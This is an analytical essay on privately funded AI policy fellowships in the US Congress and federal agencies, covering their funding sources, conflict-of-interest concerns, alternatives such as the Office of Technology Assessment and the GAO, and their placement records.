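- Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar claim about allies of Anthropic.
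- The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced a pro-Trump campaign against big AI companies to the Center for AI Safety and money from Open Philanthropy.
- The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* found former Open Philanthropy staff at the Secure AI Project, which promotes AI bills in Republican states. The group replied that the public in those states overwhelmingly supports "responsible guardrails on AI".

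At least one member of Congress has also questioned who funds the AI debate, but with a focus on foreign influence. In a July 2026 letter, Rep. Gooden's office (2026) asked the Justice Department to act on possible foreign interference in AI policy and raised the concern that groups linked to foreign countries were shaping the debate to suit China.

Some of this change of target reflects where the money is now being spent. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs aligned with AI safety or with populist opposition to AI companies spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterms. That is about 15 times the cost of the first class of fellows. Opposing super PACs, backed by venture capitalists and OpenAI money, spent $27.9 million. A donor who wants Congress to worry about AI now has much more direct options than paying a scientist to spend a year in a senator's office.

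It has also become harder to tell from a fellow's work whether a funder has had any influence. An aide who spent the day on the risks of frontier models stood out in 2023, but today the aide's boss may well have asked for that work. Lobbyists credit Moran with nudging fellow Republicans toward a stronger position on AI safety. Moran rejects that description, saying lawmakers decide their own policies. Moran's AI fellow will work on the same subjects as many Horizon fellows, but Moran is choosing the person directly rather than from a program's list.

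## The charge of conflict of interest, and who pays for the fellows

Some critics would object to these programs even if every fellow had an open mind about AI, because they think nobody should work on rules that affect the people paying them. A critic who holds this view doesn't need to show that a fellow changed a bill to favor a donor, only that the donor has something to gain and the fellow is in a position to help. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company doesn't hear its cases, and no one has to prove that the shares would have changed the verdict.

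In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. A ban based on policy interests would be very broad, because nearly every foundation has some. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation has an interest in health policy, so its fellows could hardly work on health. A ban based on financial gain would let those fellows work on health but would still stop a bank from paying for an aide on the Banking Committee.

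David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado, was more concerned about concealment. He had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, which reviewed complaints about House members. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies, and said there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." He compared it to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, using a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. The comparison is a little harsh, since Open Philanthropy had described the fellowship on its website, though a visitor who met a fellow in a senator's office would have had to look that up.

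Zach Graves, then executive director of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Bordelon that fellowships are "suboptimal", particularly when companies pay for fellows who work on issues that affect those companies. But he considers outside fellowships the least bad option if Congress won't pay for permanent technologists. Graves has some stake in the matter, because his foundation runs an AI policy workshop with Horizon.

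### The AAAS AI cohort

The six AI fellows whom AAAS placed in Senate offices in 2023 are the clearest case of AI companies helping to pay for congressional staff. Craig Mundie, who proposed the cohort that July, still advised Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and worked on the company's quantum computing project. He was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. He told Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that Congress's interest in AI was a "once in a hundred years phenomenon" and called for a more targeted program than AAAS usually ran.

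Mundie then helped raise the money. "I sent the note to my friends, many of my friends run these companies," he told Bordelon. He says he left them to decide what to do, and he contributed a small amount himself. Mundie says the effort was his personal initiative. OpenAI said he had not acted on its behalf, and Microsoft declined to comment. AAAS moved quickly, and by September 5 Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) reported that all six had Senate posts.

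Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided roughly 35 percent of the cohort's funding, according to AAAS, enough to cover about two of the six fellows. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. AAAS did not say how much each company paid.

Julia MacKenzie, the chief program officer at AAAS, said the companies had no influence over who became a fellow or where the fellows went. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI said the same. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, in which a company sends its own person to a chosen senator. But the companies' money and Mundie's idea helped bring an extra group of AI specialists to the Senate just as it was starting to consider AI laws.

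The timing of the gifts also makes them look less like ordinary charity. The regular AAAS fellowship gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. None of the five companies contributed to that program in 2023, and Google and OpenAI said they had never given to AAAS before. Google, IBM and OpenAI said their gifts were part of a commitment to help Congress understand and regulate AI. They may well have been sincere, but they also had an obvious interest in what Congress decided.

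Stretton said that most people would worry if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. One of the six fellows was working for the Senate Banking Committee. A spokesperson for its chair, Sherrod Brown, replied that Brown would "always stand up to industry and special interests". Stretton's comparison leaves out two of the safeguards: AAAS chose the fellows and mixed the companies' money with other donations. A closer comparison would be several banks paying a third of the cost of a university program that sends economists to the committee, which many people would still object to.

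Mundie's defense was that good policy requires talking to "the people who actually are doing the stuff". That is a good reason for a senator to hire someone who has built AI systems, but a much weaker reason for the companies that sell those systems to pay the person's salary.

The one-year fellowships should have ended around autumn 2024. AAAS does not appear to have published an account of what the six did or where they went next. It is also unclear whether AI companies paid for a second group. Without records of the fellows' work, nobody can say whether Stretton's concern was justified in practice.

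### Industry money in other offices

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation was more open about who paid for its fellows, as Skaggs wanted Horizon to be. In 2023 it had one technology fellow in Representative Barbara Lee's office, "presented by" Google, and another in Representative Bennie Thompson's, "presented by" Facebook. Graves called the "corporate NASCAR-style logos" attached to these fellows "very problematic", and said the arrangement was probably legal but almost certainly unethical. Both sponsors denied having any say over who the fellows were or where they worked.

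In 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly helped pay for staff in the White House science office. Bordelon also lists Schmidt Futures and the Federation of American Scientists among the groups paying for technology staff at the White House and federal agencies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Schmidt by putting people in various places and funding them. Any conflict of interest matters more at the White House, because its staff help advise the president and coordinate policy across agencies.

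Companies can also reach aides on the public payroll. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that about a dozen congressional staffers flew to Austin on an industry-funded trip to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI rules, and some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Replacing every fellow with a permanent employee would not keep industry money away from the people who write AI bills. But a trip lasts a few days, while an outside sponsor may pay a fellow's whole salary for a year.

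### Where Horizon's money comes from

Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to a June 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs. It told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors", like its fellows, span the ideological spectrum. Outsiders can check this only in part, because the law lets a charity like Horizon leave donors' names out of the public version of its tax return. What is known comes mostly from the donors' own filings. Grantable, a database built from such filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024:

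| Source | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $11.9 million | 40% |
| Sponsors of donor-advised funds | $17.7 million | 59% |
| Everyone else | $0.5 million | Less than 2% |

Horizon depended almost entirely on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna at first. The Examiner and Grantable both date the $11.8 million gift from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, to 2023. But Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* puts Horizon's total revenue for 2022 at $11,937,990, which is exactly that gift plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Horizon probably recorded the gift when Good Ventures promised it, and Good Ventures recorded it when it paid the money. If so, all of Horizon's 2022 revenue came from organizations linked to the couple. The earlier $2.9 million for the first class of fellows was separate and doesn't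 seem to have passed through Horizon's accounts.

By 2024 most of Horizon's money came through donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction right away and later recommends where the charity should send it. The sponsor is legally the giver, so the records show its name rather than the donor's. Of the $13.1 million Horizon took in that year, $11.2 million came from three sponsors: National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million), Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million) and Daffy Charitable Fund ($300,000). The stated purposes of the grants add little information. National Philanthropic Trust's grant to Horizon, a technology policy nonprofit, is labeled "health".

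The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, another sponsor, gave $6.5 million. Grantable lists this grant under 2022, but the revenue in Horizon's accounts for that year is too low to include it. The listed grants also add up to slightly more than Horizon's total revenue over the three years, so the shares in the table are approximate.

Horizon's claim to have a variety of donors may be true. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named two of them in 2023, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The Lonsdale fund isn't on Grantable's list under its own name, so its money may have come through one of the sponsors. But anyone can recommend grants through a donor-advised fund, including an AI executive or Moskovitz. When Skaggs complained about disclosure in 2023, a reporter could trace most of Horizon's money to Open Philanthropy. In 2024 Horizon appeared less dependent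 on one couple, but its donors were much harder to identify.

Horizon could solve much of this by asking its large donors for permission to publish their names. It should be able to afford to lose a few who refuse. At the end of 2024 it had $20 million in assets, almost four times what it spent that year, though its costs have probably risen since.

Horizon has also given money to other organizations in the same business. In 2023 it made seven grants worth about $1.1 million, roughly a quarter of its spending. Cause IQ, another database of nonprofit filings, lists the largest:

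| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | $543,982 | Fellowship grant |
| TechCongress | $240,000 | Fellowship grant |
| AAAS | $150,000 | General support |

These three account for about three-quarters of Horizon's giving, according to the grant tracker Impala. Remco Zwetsloot told Bordelon that the AAAS grant came from "leftover general funds" and was meant to help launch the AI cohort. So some of the cohort's funding that didn't come from AI companies probably came from Moskovitz.

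When Politico asked about conflicts of interest in October 2023, Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, both pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS fund congressional fellows too. Horizon gave money to both that year, so they were not entirely separate from it. The grants don't show that Horizon controlled either program, and TechCongress's may simply have paid for work on Horizon's behalf. But there are fewer independent sources of money than there are programs placing fellows.

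### Moskovitz's ties to AI companies

Moskovitz has both views on AI and investments in it, and these raise different concerns. In 2016 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded and ran. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Levine said this grant supported safety work and did not buy shares. Asana and OpenAI also shared a director, Adam D'Angelo.

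Moskovitz's link to Anthropic is more direct because he owns part of it. He took part in a $124 million investment round in 2021. There were personal connections as well:

- Luke Muehlhauser, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors in 2023. Levine said he had no financial interest in the company.
- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.
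- Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic in September 2023. He had also been on Horizon's advisory board at one point, according to the Examiner.

Levine called it "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were motivated by money. Moskovitz promised that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He said he had invested for the same reason he gave to charity, to make advanced AI safer.

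The promise matters much more now that Anthropic has gone public, in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz's investment was expected to be worth billions. Moskovitz had been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, but distanced himself from the company in a statement to the newspaper. He has also said publicly that Anthropic, and AI in general, may be moving too fast for society to control. He had already fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as OpenAI became more of a business.

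If Moskovitz keeps his promise, any gains from Anthropic will go to his philanthropy rather than to him. A law that hurt Anthropic's profits would still leave less money for everything his foundation supports, possibly including fellowships. But he has publicly complained that the company is moving too fast, which a funder who mainly wanted a higher share price would be unlikely to do. That makes it less likely that he is using fellows to protect an investment. The conflict remains, because an ethics rule based on interests can't depend on guessing a donor's motives.

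The connection to a fellow's daily work is also fairly remote. Moskovitz's foundation gives to Horizon, Horizon pays the fellow, and the host office decides what the fellow does. A fellow wouldn't lose their salary for writing a bill that hurt Anthropic. Horizon might worry about its next grant, but by 2024 it had other donors and substantial savings.

### Four remedies, tested on one fellow

In 2023, a former OpenAI employee was a Horizon fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office while Blumenthal was proposing licenses for advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, whose main backer owned shares in Anthropic, funded the fellow's salary. This case can be used to test the usual remedies for conflicts of interest.

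#### Refusing corporate money

TechCongress began with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but Travis Moore told Bordelon that it had since cut its ties with the technology industry. It now turns down corporate money and relies on foundations such as Knight and Ford. This rule would have kept five AI companies from funding the AAAS cohort. It would have made no difference in Blumenthal's office, because no company was paying for the fellow. The rule also doesn't stop indirect funding. TechCongress's grant from Horizon was not corporate money, but much of Horizon's money came from an investor in Anthropic.

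The distinction between a company's money and its owners' personal money is about to matter more. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Just 0.05 percent of that would pay for more than ten years of Horizon's work at its 2024 level of spending. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledge is voluntary and can be revoked, and that its value depends on the share price. Many employees will also have large sums to give away, and Anthropic will match some of their gifts by up to three to one.

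An Anthropic founder could become a major donor to a placement fellowship without breaking a ban on corporate money. If the gift went through a donor-advised fund, the public might never know. Programs that refuse corporate money should decide now whether they will accept large gifts from AI companies' founders and staff, and whether a company's match of an employee's donation counts as corporate money.

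#### Pooling the money

A program can pool money from many donors so that none pays for a particular fellow. AAAS did this with its AI cohort. If the five companies gave equal amounts, each covered about 7 percent of the cost, so none could do much damage by withdrawing. Pooling protects a program from a single demanding donor, but it works less well when the donors want similar things. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI are competitors, but all would benefit from lighter regulation.

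Pooling would have done little for Blumenthal's fellow in 2023, because most of the money in Horizon's pool came from one couple. It would work better if Horizon had several large donors with opposing interests, such as an investor in AI companies and a foundation that wants to restrict them.

#### Keeping fellows off certain subjects

Recusal would have changed the most. Under Stretton's rule about policy interests, Blumenthal's fellow, an AI specialist, could have worked on very little involving advanced AI, because Open Philanthropy had views on nearly all of it. A rule about financial gain would have barred the fellow from work on licensing, which could affect Anthropic's value, but might have allowed work on scam calls that use cloned voices.

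The narrower rule seems reasonable, but to enforce it, the fellow and the office would have to know who Horizon's donors are and what they own. That is impossible when donors are anonymous, and it could take a lot of research even when they are named. Senate rules already restrict fellows' work on their sponsor's business, but the sponsor here is Horizon, which has no AI products to sell.

#### Telling the public

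With disclosure, the fellow could still have done all the same work. The Senate's public reports would have pointed readers only to Horizon, while Skaggs's standard would also have required naming Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Horizon's website did mention the fellow's job at OpenAI, so a determined reader could have found most of this information.

Disclosure would have let other senators and reporters ask about licensing knowing the facts, though it wouldn't by itself have told Blumenthal what to do about the conflict. Disclosure also makes the other remedies possible, since nobody can avoid a donor's interests without knowing who the donor is. The best rule would probably require a program to name any donor who provides more than a small share of its budget, including donors who give through a donor-advised fund. Offices could then keep fellows off bills that would clearly benefit one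 of those donors.

An office can avoid the problem by paying for its own expert, as Representative Nathaniel Moran plans to do. Moran also sits on the House Ethics Committee, according to Irwin, and that committee writes the House's guidance on fellows.

### Conflicts that experienced fellows bring with them

None of these remedies would remove a fellow's own ties to the industry. Akin reports that the six AAAS fellows had worked in universities, federal agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google. Two of those companies also helped pay for the cohort. A program that seeks engineers with ten years of experience in AI will recruit many of them from the companies that Congress wants to regulate.

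Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that people who have worked for a big AI company don't necessarily support it, and that some are "quite critical" because of what they saw there. That is plausible, and a critical former employee can be very useful to an investigator. But a fellow may still hold shares in the company or hope to return to it. A one-year fellowship makes the hope of returning a bigger problem, because the fellow has to start looking for another job within months, and a senior engineer's most likely next employers include the companies lobbying the fellow's office.

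People who run the programs can have conflicts too. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios as a Horizon board member. He was an executive at the AI company Scale AI before he became President Trump's science adviser. A disclosure policy that covered only donors and fellows would not have applied to him, though none of this suggests that he influenced any placement.

The fellows' bosses often have investments of their own. David Moore and Donald Shaw (2026) report in *Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* that at least 106 members of Congress, or their spouses or dependent children, hold investments in AI developers, chipmakers and related companies. They put the total value at between $82.8 million and $325 million. It would be odd to require a fellow to sell Nvidia shares before working for a senator who owns some. But members have to disclose their holdings and face voters, while many fellows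 do neither.

Anthropic's stock market listing has created a difficulty for the next class of fellows. Many of its employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard, but TechCongress's 2027 fellows start in January. If the restriction also applies to former employees, a fellow who had been an engineer at Anthropic couldn't sell in time, and would have to stay out of matters affecting the company or join an office that rarely deals with AI companies. Horizon's regular fellows start in the summer, so they could probably sell first.

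## The charge that borrowed staff take the place of permanent ones

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, broadly likes technology fellowships, even industry-funded ones, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But it bothers him that Congress needs them. He asked Transformer why Congress relies on private companies for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

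Fellows usually leave within a year or two and take much of what they have learned with them. Kosar told Bordelon in 2023 that offices bring people in only briefly "and then they're rotating off", which does little to solve the underlying problem. "You get what you pay for," he also said, suggesting that Congress accepts this because the help is free.

Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation is more forgiving, calling fellowships a "really valuable kind of stopgap" for committees that have lost their experts. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who has hosted several fellows, told Bordelon that fellowships are an "essential pathway" for recruiting and training specialists. But the aide also said congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed", and that more money for hiring and keeping experts "would reduce the need for fellowships". If Kosar is right, fellowships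 may also help keep those offices' budgets tight.

Kosar is clearly right about turnover. Shorr says the standard fellowship ends just as fellows become fully effective. But aides on the public payroll leave too, and many committee aides lose their jobs when the majority changes. To keep its knowledge of technology, Congress needs experts whose jobs don't depend on one member or party. It had an office of such experts for more than two decades.

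### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because members thought they relied too heavily on executive agencies for technical advice. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Critics today say Congress is similarly outmatched by AI companies.

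The office worked mainly for committees. A chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the work. The office had up to 143 employees in its last decade and also used contractors and panels of outside experts. Its reports described the likely effects of a technology and the options open to Congress, without recommending one. It produced some 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

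Many members valued this work, but a full report could take 18 months or more and sometimes arrived after Congress had decided. Conservatives accused the office of bias, particularly over its criticism of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Other critics said it duplicated the work of other agencies. In 1995, the new Republican majority stopped funding the office and also cut House committee staff. A proposal to keep a smaller version inside the Congressional Research Service for $15 million a year failed.

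Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by providing money and appointing a board. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that members have introduced another bill to bring the office back, partly because of AI.

The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Graves told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is roughly twenty times what Horizon spent in 2024, and enough to give each of the 535 members of Congress about $187,000 a year to hire an AI specialist.

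A new assessment office and a specialist in each member's office would do different jobs. A senator who has to vote on an AI amendment tonight needs a specialist in the office, and an assessment that took 18 months would describe AI models that companies had already replaced. But both parties could use the assessment office's reports, and its staff would still be there for the next bill.

### The Government Accountability Office's team

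Congress has rebuilt part of this capacity at its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). This work began in 2002 with a trial study of using biometrics for border security, for which Congress had set aside up to $500,000. By April 2020, GAO had published 16 technology assessments.

GAO set up a separate science and technology team in January 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140. ExecutiveGov reported that the team had 59 members by the end of that year, and *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO’s Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* (Graves and Lips, 2021) reported more than 100 by April 2021. Not all of them work on assessments, because the team also audits federal science programs.

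The team's growth may have slowed since then. Transformer still put it at more than 100 staff in 2026, and GAO as a whole is shrinking. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the agency's acting head, Brown (2026), asked senators to fund 3,210 positions, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. Brown gave no separate figure for the science team but listed 44 technology assessments completed or under way since 2019, including eight about AI, on subjects such as the training data for generative models and medical diagnosis. The agency also publishes two-page summaries of technical subjects and holds weekly information sessions for congressional staff.

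Graves and Lips warned that GAO's audit procedures might not suit experimental work and that many congressional offices didn't know what the team could do for them. They also wanted the team to bring in outside experts for short projects, as the Office of Technology Assessment had done.

This last recommendation suggests that turnover does less damage in some places than in others. A visiting expert at GAO leaves behind a published report and colleagues who helped write it. But if a fellow was the only person in a senator's office who understood AI, the office may be left with memos that nobody there can update.

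### What direct hiring looks like

Governments also have ways to hire technologists themselves. Three American examples appear here beside Horizon's regular fellowship at its senior level:

| Post | Annual pay | Who pays | Speed | Term | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative Moran's AI fellow | Not announced | The member's office | Announced in October 2026 for the Congress that starts in January | One Congress, or two years | The member |
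| US Tech Force | $150,000 to $200,000 | The agency | About 500 people at work after 11 months | Two years | Agency leaders |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | From about $169,000 | The government | Class announced in April 2026 | One year | The host agency |
| Horizon senior fellow | $190,000 and up | Donors, through Horizon | Close to a year from application to first day | One year, possibly renewable | The host office |

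In the simplest arrangement, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants to hire someone with a background in AI, policy research or national security to work alongside his current legislative aide. Moran doesn't sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills, so he can't count on their expert staff to brief him. Irwin reports that other members are likely to make similar hires. But Moran announced the post only for the next Congress, so even this job may be temporary.

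The Tech Force is much larger. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs it, tests the applicants and gives agencies a list to choose from. The agencies hire and pay the fellows and assign their work, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. OPM hoped to have 1,000 people at work as early as the end of March 2026. Ten were at work by May and about 60 by June, and in November FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) put the number at about 500. Agencies weren't used to hiring from a central list, and an Energy Department official complained that getting new hires started took too long.

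Despite the delays, the Tech Force put more than three times as many people to work in its first year as TechCongress had placed in ten. But most of them are at the start of their careers, so an agency that needs someone with fifteen years in computer security would have to look elsewhere. The first to join OPM had graduated from college the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

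Publicly funded programs can involve industry too. About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, are helping to train the fellows and can lend managers to the program. The Justice Department has approved a plan that lets these managers keep their deferred compensation from the companies while they work for the government. Some ethics experts worry about this plan for much the same reason they worry about company money for fellows.

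The Presidential Innovation Fellows are closer to Horizon's senior fellows in experience, but there are only 17 of them in 2026. They went to ten agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the State Department. Their projects include AI tools that speed up permits for new infrastructure, according to the General Services Administration, which runs the program. Most of this work is about improving government services, while a Horizon fellow is more likely to advise on policy.

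Britain's AI Security Institute is exempt from civil service pay limits. It is part of the government, so taxpayers pay for it and officials decide what its staff work on. An American agency on the General Schedule can't pay as much as Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship pays senior fellows. Higher pay alone wouldn't make hiring faster or persuade people to stay, and Britain also borrows experts from industry for a year at a time.

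In December 2025, members of both parties introduced a bill to address slow federal hiring. It would create specialized teams to help agencies find and assess AI experts, according to *Bipartisan and Bicameral Bill to Recruit Top AI Talent to Federal Government* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025).

### Whether fellowships reduce permanent hiring

Technology fellowships didn't cause Congress's loss of expertise. The number of committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, according to a study that the Congressional Research Service cites. TechCongress hadn't placed anyone by then. AAAS had been sending scientists to Congress since the early 1970s, but for most of that time Congress also had permanent scientists at the Office of Technology Assessment. More recently, GAO's science team doubled in size while TechCongress was growing.

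Fellowships could still have slowed the recovery. House committees had fewer staff in 2023 than after the cuts of 1995. But Transformer's simpler explanation is that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians ask for more. TechCongress has 15 fellows in its 2026 class, while Congress has thousands of aides. The people who write its budget are unlikely to be holding back money because of so few fellows.

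The charge is more plausible for a single office. A member's budget is fixed, and staff are spending more of their time answering constituents. An office that gets an AI expert for free can use its own money to hire someone to answer mail, then ask for another fellow when the first one leaves. Senator Mike Rounds's office has had fellows from three programs. It may also employ its own AI experts, but a steady supply of fellows would give any office less reason to create a permanent job for one.

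Wyden's office had kept one TechCongress fellow on staff by 2018, but it still took an AAAS fellow in 2023 and another TechCongress fellow in 2026. Perhaps an office that already has an expert knows better how to use a second one.

Neither Kosar nor Graves named an office that had decided against hiring someone because it had a fellow. The clearest case of short-term staff following the loss of permanent ones is the government's own Tech Force. The Trump administration pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of federal jobs in 2025, then launched the program with two-year posts. Laid-off federal employees normally get priority for jobs they are qualified to do, but Nextgov/FCW reports that this rule doesn't apply to the Tech Force. By November 2026 the program had brought in one person for every 40 who had left.

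The government also has an older program for early-career technologists, the U.S. Digital Corps, which starts them at $86,000 in Washington and aims to move them into permanent jobs. It hasn't taken a new class since President Trump returned to office. The Tech Force pays far more and doesn't necessarily expect its fellows to stay, though a House bill would make it easier for them to do so. So an administration that prefers temporary staff can hire them without help from philanthropists.

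### The reply that fellows become staff

Travis Moore replies to Kosar that fellows show offices what they have been missing, and some offices then hire them. Moore told Bordelon that just under a third of TechCongress's fellows can stay in Congress, about half as many as would like to, and blamed tight budgets. If he is right, many offices want a permanent expert but can't afford one, which supports the Wyden aide's view of the problem.

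A fellow who gets a staff job doesn't always add to the permanent workforce. If the office creates a new post, Congress gains one more specialist. If the fellow fills an existing vacancy, the office may gain knowledge of AI but lose what another candidate would have brought. Counts of fellows who stayed don't distinguish new posts from filled vacancies.

Moore's reply is also weaker for federal agencies. If they follow OPM's advice not to give borrowed staff permanent jobs, they will need another borrowed employee when the first one leaves.

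Researchers could use existing records to test whether the argument holds in Congress. Both chambers publish their payrolls, and the Senate also publishes supervisors' reports on fellows. Together, the Senate's records would show whom each office employed before, during and after a fellowship. Job titles such as "legislative assistant" don't show who handles AI, so the researchers would also have to ask the offices who does.

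They would also need a fair comparison, because an office that asks for an AI fellow probably cares more about AI than most. Horizon says most of its fellows get more than one offer, so it could identify the offices that fellows turned down. If the offices that got a fellow employed more technology specialists three years later than the offices that were turned down, that would support Moore, whereas if they employed fewer, Kosar's worry would look justified. Fellows may prefer offices that are already serious about technology, which would tilt the result in Moore's favor, so a lower number at the offices that got a fellow would be especially strong evidence against Moore's view.

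Horizon and TechCongress could start by asking every host what it did when its fellow left. If an office created a permanent job, it has learned what expertise it lacked. An office that has requested a free fellow four years in a row probably doesn't plan to pay for an expert.

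## What the placement and retention records show

Horizon and TechCongress report that they find a post for nearly every fellow they choose, and that most fellows go on to other jobs in policy or public service. No one seems to have published evidence against these figures. But the two programs count different things, and neither has reported what happened to the applicants it turned down.

### How many people the programs have placed

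Horizon placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and January 2026 and was then training 35 more, its largest class so far, according to a job advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). In the same advertisement, Horizon says the fellowship has helped more than 100 experts into jobs, but that figure probably includes the 35 still in training.

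Horizon's programs had together helped more than 150 people move into technology policy, according to its review of the year. That total includes people who never held a fellowship, and the fellowship itself had placed a little over half that many. Some sources give a much higher total for the fellowship. Longterm Wiki relies on the review's figure for all programs when it lists 150 Horizon fellows placed as of December 2025, and it marks the claim as confirmed after an automated check.

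TechCongress's totals are also slightly inconsistent. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* reports 130 fellows placed by December 2025. Another 15 started in January 2026, five short of the target, which should bring the total to 145. But Roll Call reported 140 in February, and Khan wrote "nearly 140" in June. At least one of these numbers must be rounded, and about 140 is the best estimate. The 2025 class seems to have had 14 members.

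Horizon gave its matching rate as 100 percent in July 2025, in a call for applicants that Rise posted as *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and again in January 2026. In its July 2026 call, which Binghamton University reposted, it gave the rate as "nearly 100%". The 2026 class was due to look for hosts between January and July 2026, so the most likely explanation is that one or two of its 35 fellows hadn't found a host. One unmatched fellow would put the class's rate at 97 percent.

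It isn't clear whether Horizon's placement rate includes people who accept a place and then withdraw during training. If it leaves them out, the rate describes only those who went through with the search. It's also unclear whether TechCongress counts such people when it says that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement.

Even a perfect matching rate is weak evidence of how much hosts value the fellows, since hosts don't pay their salaries. The rate also depends on whom a program selects. A program can protect its rate by rejecting a brilliant engineer who has no clearance and interviews badly, even though that person might have been very useful to the one office willing to host them.

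### Which party's offices take them

The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon congressional fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats by late 2025. That difference is small. If each fellow had picked a party by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would come up about 60 percent of the time. The 15 are less than a fifth of the fellows Horizon had placed by January 2026. Most of the others worked in agencies and think tanks, or for committees that the Examiner may not have counted.

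TechCongress leans the other way, with eight members of its 2026 class working for Democrats and six for Republicans, according to its list of placements. The fifteenth works for the House Appropriations Committee, but TechCongress doesn't say for which side. TechCongress' *Our impact* names 42 senators and representatives who have hosted fellows over the years, 25 Democrats and 17 Republicans. Almost all of the gap comes from the House, where the split is 11 to 4. In the Senate it is 14 to 13.

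Fellows choose which offices to approach, so these numbers may reflect the politics of people who work in technology more than any preference TechCongress has. The numbers make it hard to describe either program as a project of one party. But they aren't evidence against Deborah Raji's objection that funders are spreading a particular set of worries about AI, because a fellow with those worries could work for a senator from either party.

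### What counts as staying

Horizon's retention figure depends partly on whether graduate school counts. In the July 2025 call, Horizon said that more than 90 percent of its alumni had moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, and that 100 percent had gone into policy and public service jobs or graduate programs. By Horizon's count, then, up to a tenth had gone into graduate programs and no one had returned to ordinary work in industry. The 2026 call repeats the first figure but not the second.

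"Policy" is broad enough that a fellow who spends a year at one think tank and then joins another counts as having stayed, even if they have never worked in government. Horizon's wording also seems to cover a job on an AI company's policy team, which is the move that worries critics concerned about conflicts of interest. Horizon names some of its alumni's employers, including the State Department and the Government Accountability Office, but doesn't say what share of alumni work in government.

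The percentage is also based on a small group, since Horizon had only "dozens" of alumni in July 2025. If there were 40, at most three had done something other than policy or government work.

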